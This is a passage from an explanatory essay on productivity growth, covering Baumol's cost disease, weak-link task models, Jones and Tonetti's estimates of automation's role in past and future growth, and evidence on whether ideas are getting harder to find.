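The difference from Nordhaus's figures comes partly from the choice of comparison. The industry mix changed gradually, so comparing growth under the starting mix with actual growth gives a smaller drag than comparing it with growth under the final mix. Duernecker and his co-authors also adjusted hours for workers' skills, and their data include the 2010s, when the drag was small.

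The drag on labour productivity is smaller than the drag on TFP for two reasons. Many industries with slow productivity growth have high output per worker, so the average rises when workers move into them. Industries with slow TFP growth also tended to add capital quickly, which made up for some of the difference. The negative figure for the 1970s means the shift between industries raised growth in that decade. Duernecker and colleagues think this probably reflects the oil shocks, which distorted the measured output of shrinking industries.

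The figures also limit how much of the 1970s slowdown the cost disease can explain. Actual TFP growth fell from 1.10 percent a year in the 1960s to 0.35 percent in the 1970s. With the old industry weights, it would have fallen slightly more, from 1.30 to 0.53 percent. The shift in weights matters more for the 1980s, when growth would have partly recovered without it.

In *Sectoral Determinants of Aggregate Productivity Growth*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Sarte and Taylor (2025) reached a similar result with only five sectors. They calculated that labour productivity would have grown by 1.72 percent a year up to 2021 if the industry mix had stayed as it was in 1947, compared with 1.48 percent with the actual mix. The brief elsewhere gives the postwar average as 1.9 percent, so the difference of 0.24 percentage points is more reliable than either growth rate.

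| Sector | Earlier share of GDP | Share of GDP in 2021 | Labour productivity growth per year, 1947–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 17% (1953) | 6% | 3.58% |
| Nondurable goods | 24% (1947) | 8% | 3.27% |
| Software, research and professional services | 4% (1947) | 13% | 2.40% |
| Other services | 53% (1947) | 69% | 1.19% |

Durable goods, which include computers, had the fastest productivity growth of any sector. That growth rose to 4.9 percent a year after 1990, but by then the sector was too small to have much effect on total productivity growth. Most of the decline in share came from manufacturing in general, since computers were never a large enough part of the economy for their own shrinking share to matter much.

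Estimates for Europe vary more. Some show a negligible drag on growth, while in others a shift towards the services with the slowest productivity growth accounts for much of the recent slowdown.

### Which services are stagnant?

Baumol believed that the nature of an activity determines whether its productivity can keep rising, but his own examples have a mixed record. He expected retailing to absorb more and more workers because he thought it could not improve steadily, even with supermarkets and self-service. In the figures that Duernecker and his co-authors compiled, output per skill-adjusted hour in retailing grew by 2.12 percent a year after the war, well above the average of 1.24 percent for all services. It grew by 1.46 percent in the industry that combines the performing arts with spectator sports and museums. As Baumol expected, it grew slowly in education, at 0.65 percent, and in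 hospitals and nursing homes, at 0.11 percent.

Some of the slow industries work mainly with computers. Productivity grew by 0.83 percent a year in computer systems design and by 0.58 percent in data processing and internet publishing. A business can therefore use an input that improves very fast and still have slow productivity growth, if skilled labour makes up most of its costs.

Industries can also move between the faster and slower groups, so an industry's past record does not determine its future. Of 37 service industries, 15 switched groups between 1947–83 and 1983–2019, 11 of them from the faster to the slower. The grouping is still fairly stable, because those 15 accounted for only about a fifth of service output.

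Some of the measured stagnation may not be real. Over the whole postwar period, productivity fell in seven of the 37 industries, including restaurants and bars, where it fell by 0.50 percent a year. If expensive restaurants with many waiters replace cheap ones, and statisticians count the extra labour but miss the better meals, measured productivity falls even if actual productivity does not. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians largely value them at what they cost to provide, which leaves little room for measured productivity to rise.

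Mismeasurement of this kind would mean that the growing sectors are improving faster than the figures show, and that the drag is smaller than it looks. But it cannot explain every case. Labour productivity in American construction has fallen by 1 percent a year since 1990, and Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, cited by Sarte and Taylor, find that builders really have become less efficient at using labour and materials.

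### Slow services that firms buy

Another objection is that Baumol's slow sectors sell to consumers, while many services sell mainly to other firms. Oulton (2001), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, shows that moving workers into such services can raise total growth even if the services' own productivity grows slowly. Hartwig and Krämer (2023), in *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, consider this objection more important than mismeasurement.

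Suppose people buy only cars. Car makers become 2 percent more productive each year, and accountants, who work only for car makers, become 1 percent more productive. If accounting makes up 10 percent of the cost of a car, total productivity grows by 2 percent plus a tenth of 1 percent, or 2.1 percent. The car makers then close their own accounts departments and buy more from the accounting firms, until accounting makes up 30 percent of their costs. Total productivity growth rises to 2.3 percent, even though workers have moved to an industry where productivity grows more slowly.

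The reason is that Hulten's weights involve double counting. Consumers still buy only cars, so the car industry's weight stays at 100 percent even as the accountants' weight rises from 10 to 30 percent. Each improvement the accountants make lowers the cost of cars. In Baumol's model, by contrast, a stagnant sector can gain weight only at the expense of a progressive one.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, productivity in business services must be growing at least a little, because giving more weight to a sector with zero growth adds nothing to overall growth. Second, car makers must substitute readily between bought-in services and their own staff. If accounting services get 1 percent cheaper each year relative to wages, for example, car makers will spend a growing share of their costs on them only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. If consumers also buy slow services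 directly, the fall in growth that Baumol predicted eventually returns, because consumer spending still shifts towards those services.

*Must the growth rate decline?* argues that this matters in practice because finance and business services, which sell heavily to other firms, were expanding fastest. The newest American study, *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth* (Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn, 2026), supports a version of this idea, but for investment. It separates three uses of output: household consumption, the materials and services that firms buy and use up, and investment. Services have gained share from goods in all three since 1947.

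The consequences differ because relative prices moved in different directions. Services for consumption, such as health care, and services that firms use up in production, such as finance, became more expensive relative to goods. Services for investment, mainly software and research, became cheaper. Earlier studies missed this decline because only about 5 percent of service output goes to investment, so the prices of investment services barely affect the average for all services. In investment, firms also switched readily to the input that was getting cheaper, which moved spending towards the fastest-improving producers.

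Gaggl and his co-authors estimated each effect by running a model of the economy with the shares in one use held constant. The shift within consumption lowered total growth in GDP per worker between 1947 and 2019 by about 3 percent of its actual amount, and the shift within materials and bought-in services lowered it by about 4 percent. The shift within investment raised it by about 5 percent, and by about 20 percent from 2000 on. GDP per worker grew by about 1.4 percent a year over the whole period, so each effect over that period was less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Together, the three effects nearly cancel out.

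That is a much smaller net drag than Duernecker and his co-authors found. At least part of the difference probably comes from the number of sectors. This model divides each use only into goods and services, so it cannot capture a shift from telecommunications to nursing homes. It also does not test Oulton's argument directly, because it assumes that firms always spend the same fraction of their costs on materials and bought-in services, which rules out the kind of outsourcing in the car example.

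The two studies agree that the cost disease need not get worse. If productivity in each sector keeps growing at its 2010–20 pace, Gaggl and colleagues project that growth in GDP per worker will rise slightly, from 0.66 percent a year in 2032 to 0.87 percent in 2070. Both rates are low because productivity grew slowly in the 2010s. Duernecker and colleagues expect a smaller drag because goods production is already down to about a fifth of the economy, which leaves few workers to move into services. They also find that people substitute fairly readily between services with fast and slow productivity growth. The slow services' share of service output rose until the 1970s and has changed little since.

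### Constant growth with shifting sectors

Ngai and Pissarides object to Baumol's forecast on theoretical grounds. They accept that costs rise and that workers move to slow sectors when σ is below one, but total growth stays constant in their model. *Balanced Growth with Structural Change* (2004), an earlier version of their article, calls Baumol's conclusion "overly pessimistic".

Their model adds capital, which Baumol had left out to keep the mathematics simple. One sector, manufacturing, produces all the machines, and every sector uses them. If TFP in manufacturing grows steadily, machines keep getting cheaper relative to wages, and every sector gets more of them per worker. For the capital stock to grow at a constant rate, households must also save a constant fraction of income while interest rates change. Households do this exactly under only one form of preferences, but Ngai and Pissarides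 show that growth stays close to constant under others.

The constant growth rate depends on the unit of measurement. Ngai and Pissarides value all output in manufactured goods. An hour of nursing exchanges for more manufactured goods every year, so nursing output grows in value even if nurses treat no more patients. In the earlier example of two sectors with σ at 0.5, total output grows by a constant 5 percent a year when measured in the fast sector's goods. Statistical offices instead weight each sector's growth by its current share, and by that measure the same economy's growth falls from 2.5 to 1.1 percent.

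Ngai and Pissarides reply that spending shares change so slowly that a chart of American income per person since 1929 looks almost the same in either unit. Duernecker and colleagues object that constant growth in such models has led economists to overlook a real slowdown. Their objection is sound when the question is why GDP per person has grown steadily, because GDP uses the official weights.

Even with the official weights, adding capital removes Baumol's most alarming result, because growth can fall as workers move to slow sectors but not to zero. Suppose that TFP in manufacturing grows by 2 percent a year and that capital receives 38 percent of income in every sector. Capital per worker then grows by 2/0.62, or 3.2 percent a year. This raises output per worker by 38 percent of 3.2, or about 1.2 percent a year, even in a sector with no TFP growth of its own. The calculation assumes that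 every sector uses machines equally well, which is more realistic for a hospital than for a string quartet.

### The drag and the 2 percent growth rate

The cost disease explains why rapid productivity growth in a few sectors does not permanently raise total growth. As those sectors' products get cheaper, their share of spending falls, so they contribute less to the total. But the measured effect is small compared with the gap between the growth rates of technology and income. If the industry mix of the late 1940s had lasted, American labour productivity would have grown by about 1.7 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

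The theory also takes each sector's productivity growth as given, so it can't explain why average growth has been about 2 percent rather than 1 or 5. On its own, a continuing shift towards slow sectors should make growth decline gradually, as in the worked example. American labour productivity growth did slow, from 2.3 percent a year in 1947–87 to 1.4 percent in 1988–2021, but income per person has stayed near its 2 percent trend since the late nineteenth century, even as most workers moved from farms to factories and then to services. Something else, such as faster progress in the remaining progressive sectors or more people in paid work, must have offset the drag, and Baumol's model doesn't explain why it did so almost exactly.

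## The view that production is held back by its slowest tasks

Baumol's slow sectors sell separate products, such as concerts and schooling, but slow tasks can also hold back the production of a single good. To sell a phone, a company has to design, manufacture and market it, run shops and look after customers. Faster computers help a lot with some of the design work but very little with the shops, and a failure at any stage can destroy much of the phone's value. Jones, who uses the iPhone as his example, calls such stages weak links.

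The cost disease limits growth as spending shifts between industries, whereas weak links would limit it even in an economy with only one industry. Both arguments require an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, between consumer products in Baumol's case and between production tasks in this one. Jones (2025) draws directly on Baumol for the idea that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

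### The O-ring and the weakest link

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets, brittle. The quality of the shuttle's other parts made no difference. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) applied this idea to production with a model in which making a product takes several tasks, and a worker's mistake in any one of them lowers the value of the whole product.

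In the simplest case, the value of output is proportional to the workers' success rates multiplied together. Ten workers who each succeed 99 percent of the time deliver 90 percent of the possible value, while ten who each succeed 95 percent of the time deliver only 60 percent. Small differences in skill therefore make large differences in output, which Kremer used to explain part of the income gap between countries. The model also explains why skilled workers end up in the same firms. Replacing a 95 percent worker with a 99 percent one adds about 45 percent more value when the other nine succeed 99 percent of the time than when they succeed 95 percent of the time, so the better team will pay more for the better worker.

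In Kremer's model, progress in one task can raise output only by a limited amount. If the success rate of one of the ten tasks rises from 95 percent to 100 percent, output rises by about 5 percent, and the task cannot be improved further. Computing has no such limit, because a machine can always do more calculations per second. The argument therefore applies to computers only if extra calculations lose value when other tasks do not keep up.

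Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, used this property, called complementarity, to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. A factory with an unreliable electricity supply gains little from better machines. Jones combined complementarity with a multiplier. About half the value of what firms produce pays for goods and services from other firms, so when every firm becomes 1 percent more productive, its supplies get cheaper too. That adds another half a percent to the gain, then a quarter, and so on, up to a total of 2 percent.

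Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with textile looms and steam engines, in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, machines take over more tasks at an assumed pace, but neither machines nor people get better at any given task. Automating a task spreads the existing machines more thinly and concentrates workers on the tasks that remain. Tasks that are hard to automate can hold growth back in this model, but growth can explode if machines take over every task, including research.

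Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026) illustrates the argument with a routine step in statistics, inverting a matrix. Computers do this at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones also points out that damage to a single link can cause great harm, so a criminal who used AI to hack the financial system could do such harm long before most of the economic gains arrive.

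The same reasoning applies within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do much more than read scans. He expects wages to fall only in jobs where AI can take over every task, such as driving for Uber.

### The task model

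Jones and Tonetti combine these ideas in one model. Total output *Y* depends on how much of each task gets done, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

1/*Y*ᵖ = *a*₁/*Y*₁ᵖ + *a*₂/*Y*₂ᵖ + …, where *p* = (1 − σ)/σ

The *a*s are fixed weights for the importance of each task. When σ is below one, *p* is positive, so a task that is done very little has a large term in the sum, which pulls total output down. If a task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero, but the other terms remain, so output stays finite.

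The simplest example has two equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5, which makes *p* equal to 1. Both tasks start at a level of 1, and only the first improves:

| Output of the first task | Total output | First task's share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

Doubling productivity in the first task raises total output by a third. A tenfold improvement brings 82 percent of the maximum possible gain from improving that task, and a further hundredfold improvement raises output by only about 10 percent. The first task's share of cost shrinks as it improves, much as computers' share of income has since 2000.

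Either machines or people can do each task:

*Y*ᵢ = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × workers

In this model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever costs less. For example, a clerk who sorts 500 letters an hour for $20 costs 4 cents a letter, and a machine that sorts 1,000 an hour for $50 costs 5 cents, so the firm keeps the clerk. Once the machine can sort 1,300 letters an hour, its cost drops below 4 cents a letter and the firm automates the task. The firm would also switch to the original machine if the clerk's wage rose to $26. However, it is difficult to make up for too little of one task by doing more of another.

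The list of tasks is fixed, so new technology enters the model as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti avoid adding tasks because, with σ below one, a new task could easily become another bottleneck and lower output. As a result, the model is of little use for valuing entirely new products, which can enter only through a general productivity term.

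### What infinite productivity would be worth

The model gives a formula for the most that progress in any set of tasks can add to output. In a competitive market, a task's share of total cost equals its term divided by the whole sum. If the tasks that machines are about to perfect have a combined cost share *s*, the terms for all the other tasks add up to (1 − *s*)/*Y*ᵖ. Infinite productivity removes the perfected tasks from the sum and leaves the rest as they were:

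1/*Y*ᵖ (after) = (1 − *s*)/*Y*ᵖ (before)

Solving for the ratio of the two outputs, and using the fact that 1/*p* equals σ/(1 − σ), gives:

*Y* (after) ÷ *Y* (before) = (1/(1 − *s*)) ^ (σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With a σ of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so perfect, unlimited and free software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98. That is a gain of about 2 percent, or about one year of normal growth. With a σ of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer because most estimates for capital and labour are below one, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

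They also apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of national income, and they assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, so *s* is one third. With σ at 0.3, the exponent is 0.43, and 1.5 to the power of 0.43 is 1.19, a gain of 19 percent. (Their March 2026 draft gives 18 percent.) Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the 19 percent from Jones's published essay but describes cognitive labour as half of all economic inputs, for which the formula would give 35 percent.

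| Cost share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 85% (17 of 20 equal links) | 2.3 times | 6.7 times | 296 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The columns differ far more for large shares than for small ones. Perfect software adds little at any σ in this range. Automating most of the economy yields a gain equal to a few decades of ordinary growth if σ is 0.3, but a complete transformation if σ is 0.75. As σ approaches one, the gain grows without limit, even for software.

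The formula assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same. This is reasonable for software but much less so for cognitive work, because machines that did all cognitive work would free about half the country's labour. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3 and no new capital, total output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of the published 19 percent. This gain is still limited, equal to about 20 years of normal growth, though extra investment would add to it.

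### Past growth and the lead of machines over people

A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this to growth from new companies. Apple and Google added almost nothing to the economy in their first year, and their contribution is large only if it includes what they did afterwards.

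Jones and Tonetti therefore divide TFP growth into a base rate and a bonus on the tasks that machines do:

TFP growth = base growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Base growth includes people getting better at given tasks and any other source of progress, such as better products. The capital share is the right weight because it measures the share of production costs that goes to machines. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and the capital share averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti put base growth at −0.1 percent a year and the machines' lead over people at 3.6 percentage points a year. The bonus is 35 percent of 3.6 points, or about 1.3 points a year, which accounts for all of TFP growth.

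The estimate of base growth starts from output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which rose by 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises this figure even if nobody gets better at any task, because workers move into the remaining tasks and each gets more labour. With σ at 0.3, every 1 percent of the remaining tasks that machines take over raises the figure by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, percent. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, enough to explain a rise of 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than the actual 2.3 percent.

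The claim that people hardly improved is more plausible than it sounds because it compares people working without machines, and the official statistics already subtract the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, would be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

Strictly, 3.6 points is a minimum, and it depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks firms automate first use, on average, at least as much labour as the ones they leave to people. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Long calculations take people many hours and machines almost no time, whereas walking and handling objects come naturally to people and are difficult for machines.

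To find out how much automation mattered, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines and people would have kept improving at their actual rates, but machines would have done only the tasks they already did in 1950. As those tasks became cheap, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42 percent. With capital's share so small, improvements in machines would have added less to growth, and TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 percent.

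| Sector | Freeze begins | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

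All the figures in the last two columns are minimums. The losses are smaller in most individual industries partly because the freeze starts later and has less time to take effect. Agriculture lost less even when the freeze starts in 1950, because capital already received a large share of its income and machines had the smallest lead there.

The calculation holds the pace of invention fixed. This is useful for accounting but unrealistic as history, because inventors would probably have worked on different machines if firms had been unable to automate new tasks.

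These results offer one explanation of steady growth. Better machines push the capital share down by making the tasks they do cheap, and automation pushes it back up by giving machines more tasks. In a 2024 article, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed that the two forces can balance, so that growth stays constant while automation continues. The American capital share was about 35 percent in 1950 and 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000. When the capital share and the lead of machines over people are both stable, TFP growth is stable too. Even a very large improvement in one kind of machine changes little, because the tasks that machine does soon make up a small part of total cost.

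### An AI model as the measuring instrument

Much of this depends on the automation rate, for which no official statistics exist. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but decided that it would take too long and that the assistants would judge tasks inconsistently. They instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them.

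They first asked ChatGPT to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and be possible for people to do. For motor vehicles, their instructions suggested engine assembly, windshield installation, exterior painting and factory management. They then asked ChatGPT what percentage of each task machines did, every ten years from 1957 to 2017. The automated share for each year is the unweighted average across all tasks. For private business as a whole, it was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

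It is hard to know how much to trust these numbers. Deciding what counts as a separate task takes judgement, as does estimating the percentage of "factory management" that machines did in 1967. The instructions for motor vehicles also ask ChatGPT to consider the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the farming version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to estimate the margin of error, but they had not done so by the March 2026 draft.

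They did test what would happen if the true automation rate were half as high. For private business, the machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and base growth rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent, so automation explains almost none of TFP growth. The lead remains clearly positive in retailing (2.2 points) and computers (2.0) but turns negative in software. The choice of σ matters less. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lead in private business is 2.2 points and the freeze removes 57 percent of TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, the lead is 6.2 points and the freeze removes 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen.

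The main result also changed between versions. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that a freeze in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth. They warned that the use of ChatGPT was the main weakness in their results. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave that February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The 87 percent figure is best read as one calculation from an uncertain input. The more reliable finding is that machines' contribution fades if they only ever improve at the same tasks.

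### Two simulations of the future

In the second half of the paper, automation leads to more automation. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, and research produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better. As machines improve relative to wages, firms automate more tasks, in research as well as in production. Output rises, which pays for more research.

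Jones and Tonetti run this model from 2020 with two settings. In one, machines continue to outpace people by 3.6 points a year, as they did in private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Jones calls the second case "Moore's Law everywhere" in slides from May 2026. The figures in the slides are slightly higher than those in the March draft and are undated, so the May column below assumes the same years.

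| | March 2026 draft | May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| **Past patterns continue** | | |
| Growth per year by 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with steady growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| **All machines improve like computers** | | |
| Growth per year at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth per year in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth per year in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the first case, the acceleration would be hard to notice within a working life. In the second, income in the March draft becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite income comes from the equations, which include no limits on energy or materials, but the years before it would already look nothing like the past. American nonfarm business output grew by only 2.6 percent in 2025, so the economy is clearly not on this path so far. The dates are more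 useful as the number of years after such a change begins, if it does.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If they can take over everything, growth explodes in both cases. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth peaks and then falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. But if past patterns continue, the paths look the same for the first 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures in 2050 or 2075 which path the economy was on.

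The strength of the feedback explains the slow start. In the model's long run, when total output grows by 1 percent, the research it pays for raises income per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above one, growth feeds on itself and explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at the population growth rate multiplied by Φ/(1 − Φ). Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ from the pace of human improvement, the automation rate and the economy's initial growth rate of 3 percent, of which 1 point is population growth:

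Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

The computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent a year gives a Φ of about 2. Private business has a rate of 1.7 percent, which gives a Φ close to 1, and the full calibration puts it at 0.95. With that value and population growth of 1 percent, economic growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, but it would barely rise by the end of this century.

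This result is as sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates as the historical result is. If the automation rate were half as high, the formula would give a Φ of about 0.57, and the model would predict that growth eventually slows to around 1.3 percent a year.

Another assumption raises future growth. Jones and Tonetti set human improvement at 0.5 percent a year by their own judgement. Because they had found base growth of −0.1 percent, this implies that some unexplained factor has been lowering productivity by 0.6 percent a year. In the simulations they let that effect fade slowly to zero, which would raise growth by as much as 0.6 percentage points. That is more than the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent that the March draft shows by 2075, so some of the projected acceleration does not come from faster automation.

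Critics outside the project think the simulations are too cautious. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, based on the expectation that robots will soon do general work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that firms would direct research at the tasks that hold them back. Jones points to self-driving cars as a reason for patience. Robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

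The simulations also assume that ideas become harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same rate, and that additional research can come only from economic growth and the automation of research. For similar reasons, Jones allows for a more pessimistic reading of the past. The inventions of the last 150 years may have kept growth from slowing down, and AI may be the next great idea that keeps it at 2 percent for a while longer.

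## The view that each advance costs more research and yields less benefit

Jones and Tonetti's assumption that ideas become harder to find comes from work on how much research technical progress requires. The fall in the price of computing depended on research by chip makers, and each further step has taken more of it. A related argument is that buyers may gain little from these advances, since a computer that does ten times as many calculations may be only slightly more useful.

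### The research behind Moore's Law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth rate of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth that one researcher produces in a year. For decades, the number of transistors on a given area of a computer chip doubled about every two years, a nearly constant logarithmic growth rate of 35 percent a year. If the number of researchers rose over that time, research productivity must have fallen in proportion.

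In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and his co-authors estimated how many people work on Moore's Law, since nobody publishes a count. They collected the research budgets of more than 35 companies and used patents to work out how much of each went to semiconductors. They then divided total semiconductor spending by the average earnings of college graduates to get the number of graduates the money could have hired.

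By this measure, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each one took roughly 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

The result depends somewhat on the choice of wage. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. Average graduate earnings would then understate how much the price of a good researcher has risen, and the method would overstate how many researchers companies hired. With GDP per person in place of graduate earnings, the rise is about elevenfold instead of eighteenfold. The same substitution gives these results for other fields:

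| Field | Period | Change in research productivity, per year | Extra research needed for each 1% of progress (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 2.6% |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 0.2% |
| US farming (TFP) | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 1.5% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −5.0% to −8.7% | 3.7% to 6.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.2% to +2.4% | −1.8% to 1.6% |
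| Sales per worker in listed companies | three decades | −3.8% | 0.9% |

The ranges for crops depend on which kinds of research count. Cotton is the only case where research productivity may have risen. A 2020 follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, mentioned on the blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and also found that progress required more research than before.

### Why steady growth can need ever more researchers

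A short equation describes this pattern. If *A* is the level of technology and *H* is the number of researchers, then:

growth rate of *A* = δ*H* ÷ *A*ᵝ

Here δ stands for how good researchers are at their work, and β for how quickly past discoveries make the next ones harder. When β is zero, more researchers mean faster growth. Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model had this property, which fits the record badly. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) shows that American companies' research spending has tripled after inflation since 1977, while their sales per worker have grown at a roughly constant rate.

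When β is above zero, growth stays constant only if *H* rises as fast as *A*ᵝ:

growth of researchers = β × growth of technology

For chips, this gives 0.2 × 35, or 7 percent more researchers a year. For the whole economy, TFP growth of 1 percent a year requires research to grow by 2.6 percent a year, doubling every 27 years. But doubling the density of chips raises the research needed to keep up the same pace by only about 15 percent, while doubling the economy's TFP raises it sixfold. Research productivity fell quickly in chips only because density doubled so often.

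The equation can also explain why growth is steady, which Baumol's model could not. If technology grows faster than the research effort supports, the easier ideas run out sooner and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers catches up with the difficulty of the problems and growth picks up. Growth therefore drifts towards the growth rate of research divided by β, although the adjustment takes decades. This explanation works only if research effort has grown at a fairly steady pace.

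Suppose instead that the number of researchers stops rising when TFP growth is 1 percent a year and β is 2.6. Growth then falls to 0.43 percent after 50 years. If a new tool such as the computer doubles every researcher's productivity while growth is still 1 percent, growth jumps to 2 percent. Researchers then use up the easier ideas faster, and growth is back at 1 percent after 19 years. An economy with a fixed number of researchers would need a tool this powerful about every 27 years to average 1 percent growth.

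Great inventions could therefore have kept growth from slowing, as Jones suggests, without ever raising its long-run rate. In this model, growth also came from the rising share of Americans employed in research, which cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. If no new tools arrive and the population grows 1 percent a year, TFP would eventually grow by less than 0.4 percent a year.

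### Disputes over the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for research. The choice of benchmark matters enormously for chips. Over 21 doublings, the number of transistors added in each two-year period grew about two-million-fold, so the number added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. The choice matters much less for crops. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so counting bushels or pounds instead of percentages would offset only a twofold fall in research productivity. Percentages are the right benchmark for explaining income, which grows by a steady percentage, but a fall in research productivity measured in percentages does not mean that each researcher discovers less.

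Fort and her co-authors raise the more serious objection that Bloom and his co-authors infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort's team counted ideas separately, by matching patents to confidential census records from 1977 to 2021, which cover all American companies with employees.

Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies relied on, but those companies' share of patents shrank from 63 to 55 percent. Counts weighted by later citations, or limited to breakthrough patents, rose both overall and among listed companies. Extra research also became more productive. When a company raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and by 4.8 percent at the end.

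Companies whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth that patents don't account for fell, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues do not identify the cause, which could be regulation, changes in competition, or companies learning less from each other's ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

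These results count against a β as high as 2.6, but they do not rule out a lower one. In the equation above, each researcher produces δ*A*¹⁻ᵝ new ideas a year. If β is between zero and one, that number rises as knowledge accumulates, even though each researcher adds a shrinking percentage to the total. Patents per dollar can therefore rise while steady growth still requires more research. Patent counts also leave out the many ideas that are never patented. Both sides accept that research spending has risen much faster than growth, but they disagree about whether the difficulty lies in discovery or in what happens afterwards.

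### What more computing buys

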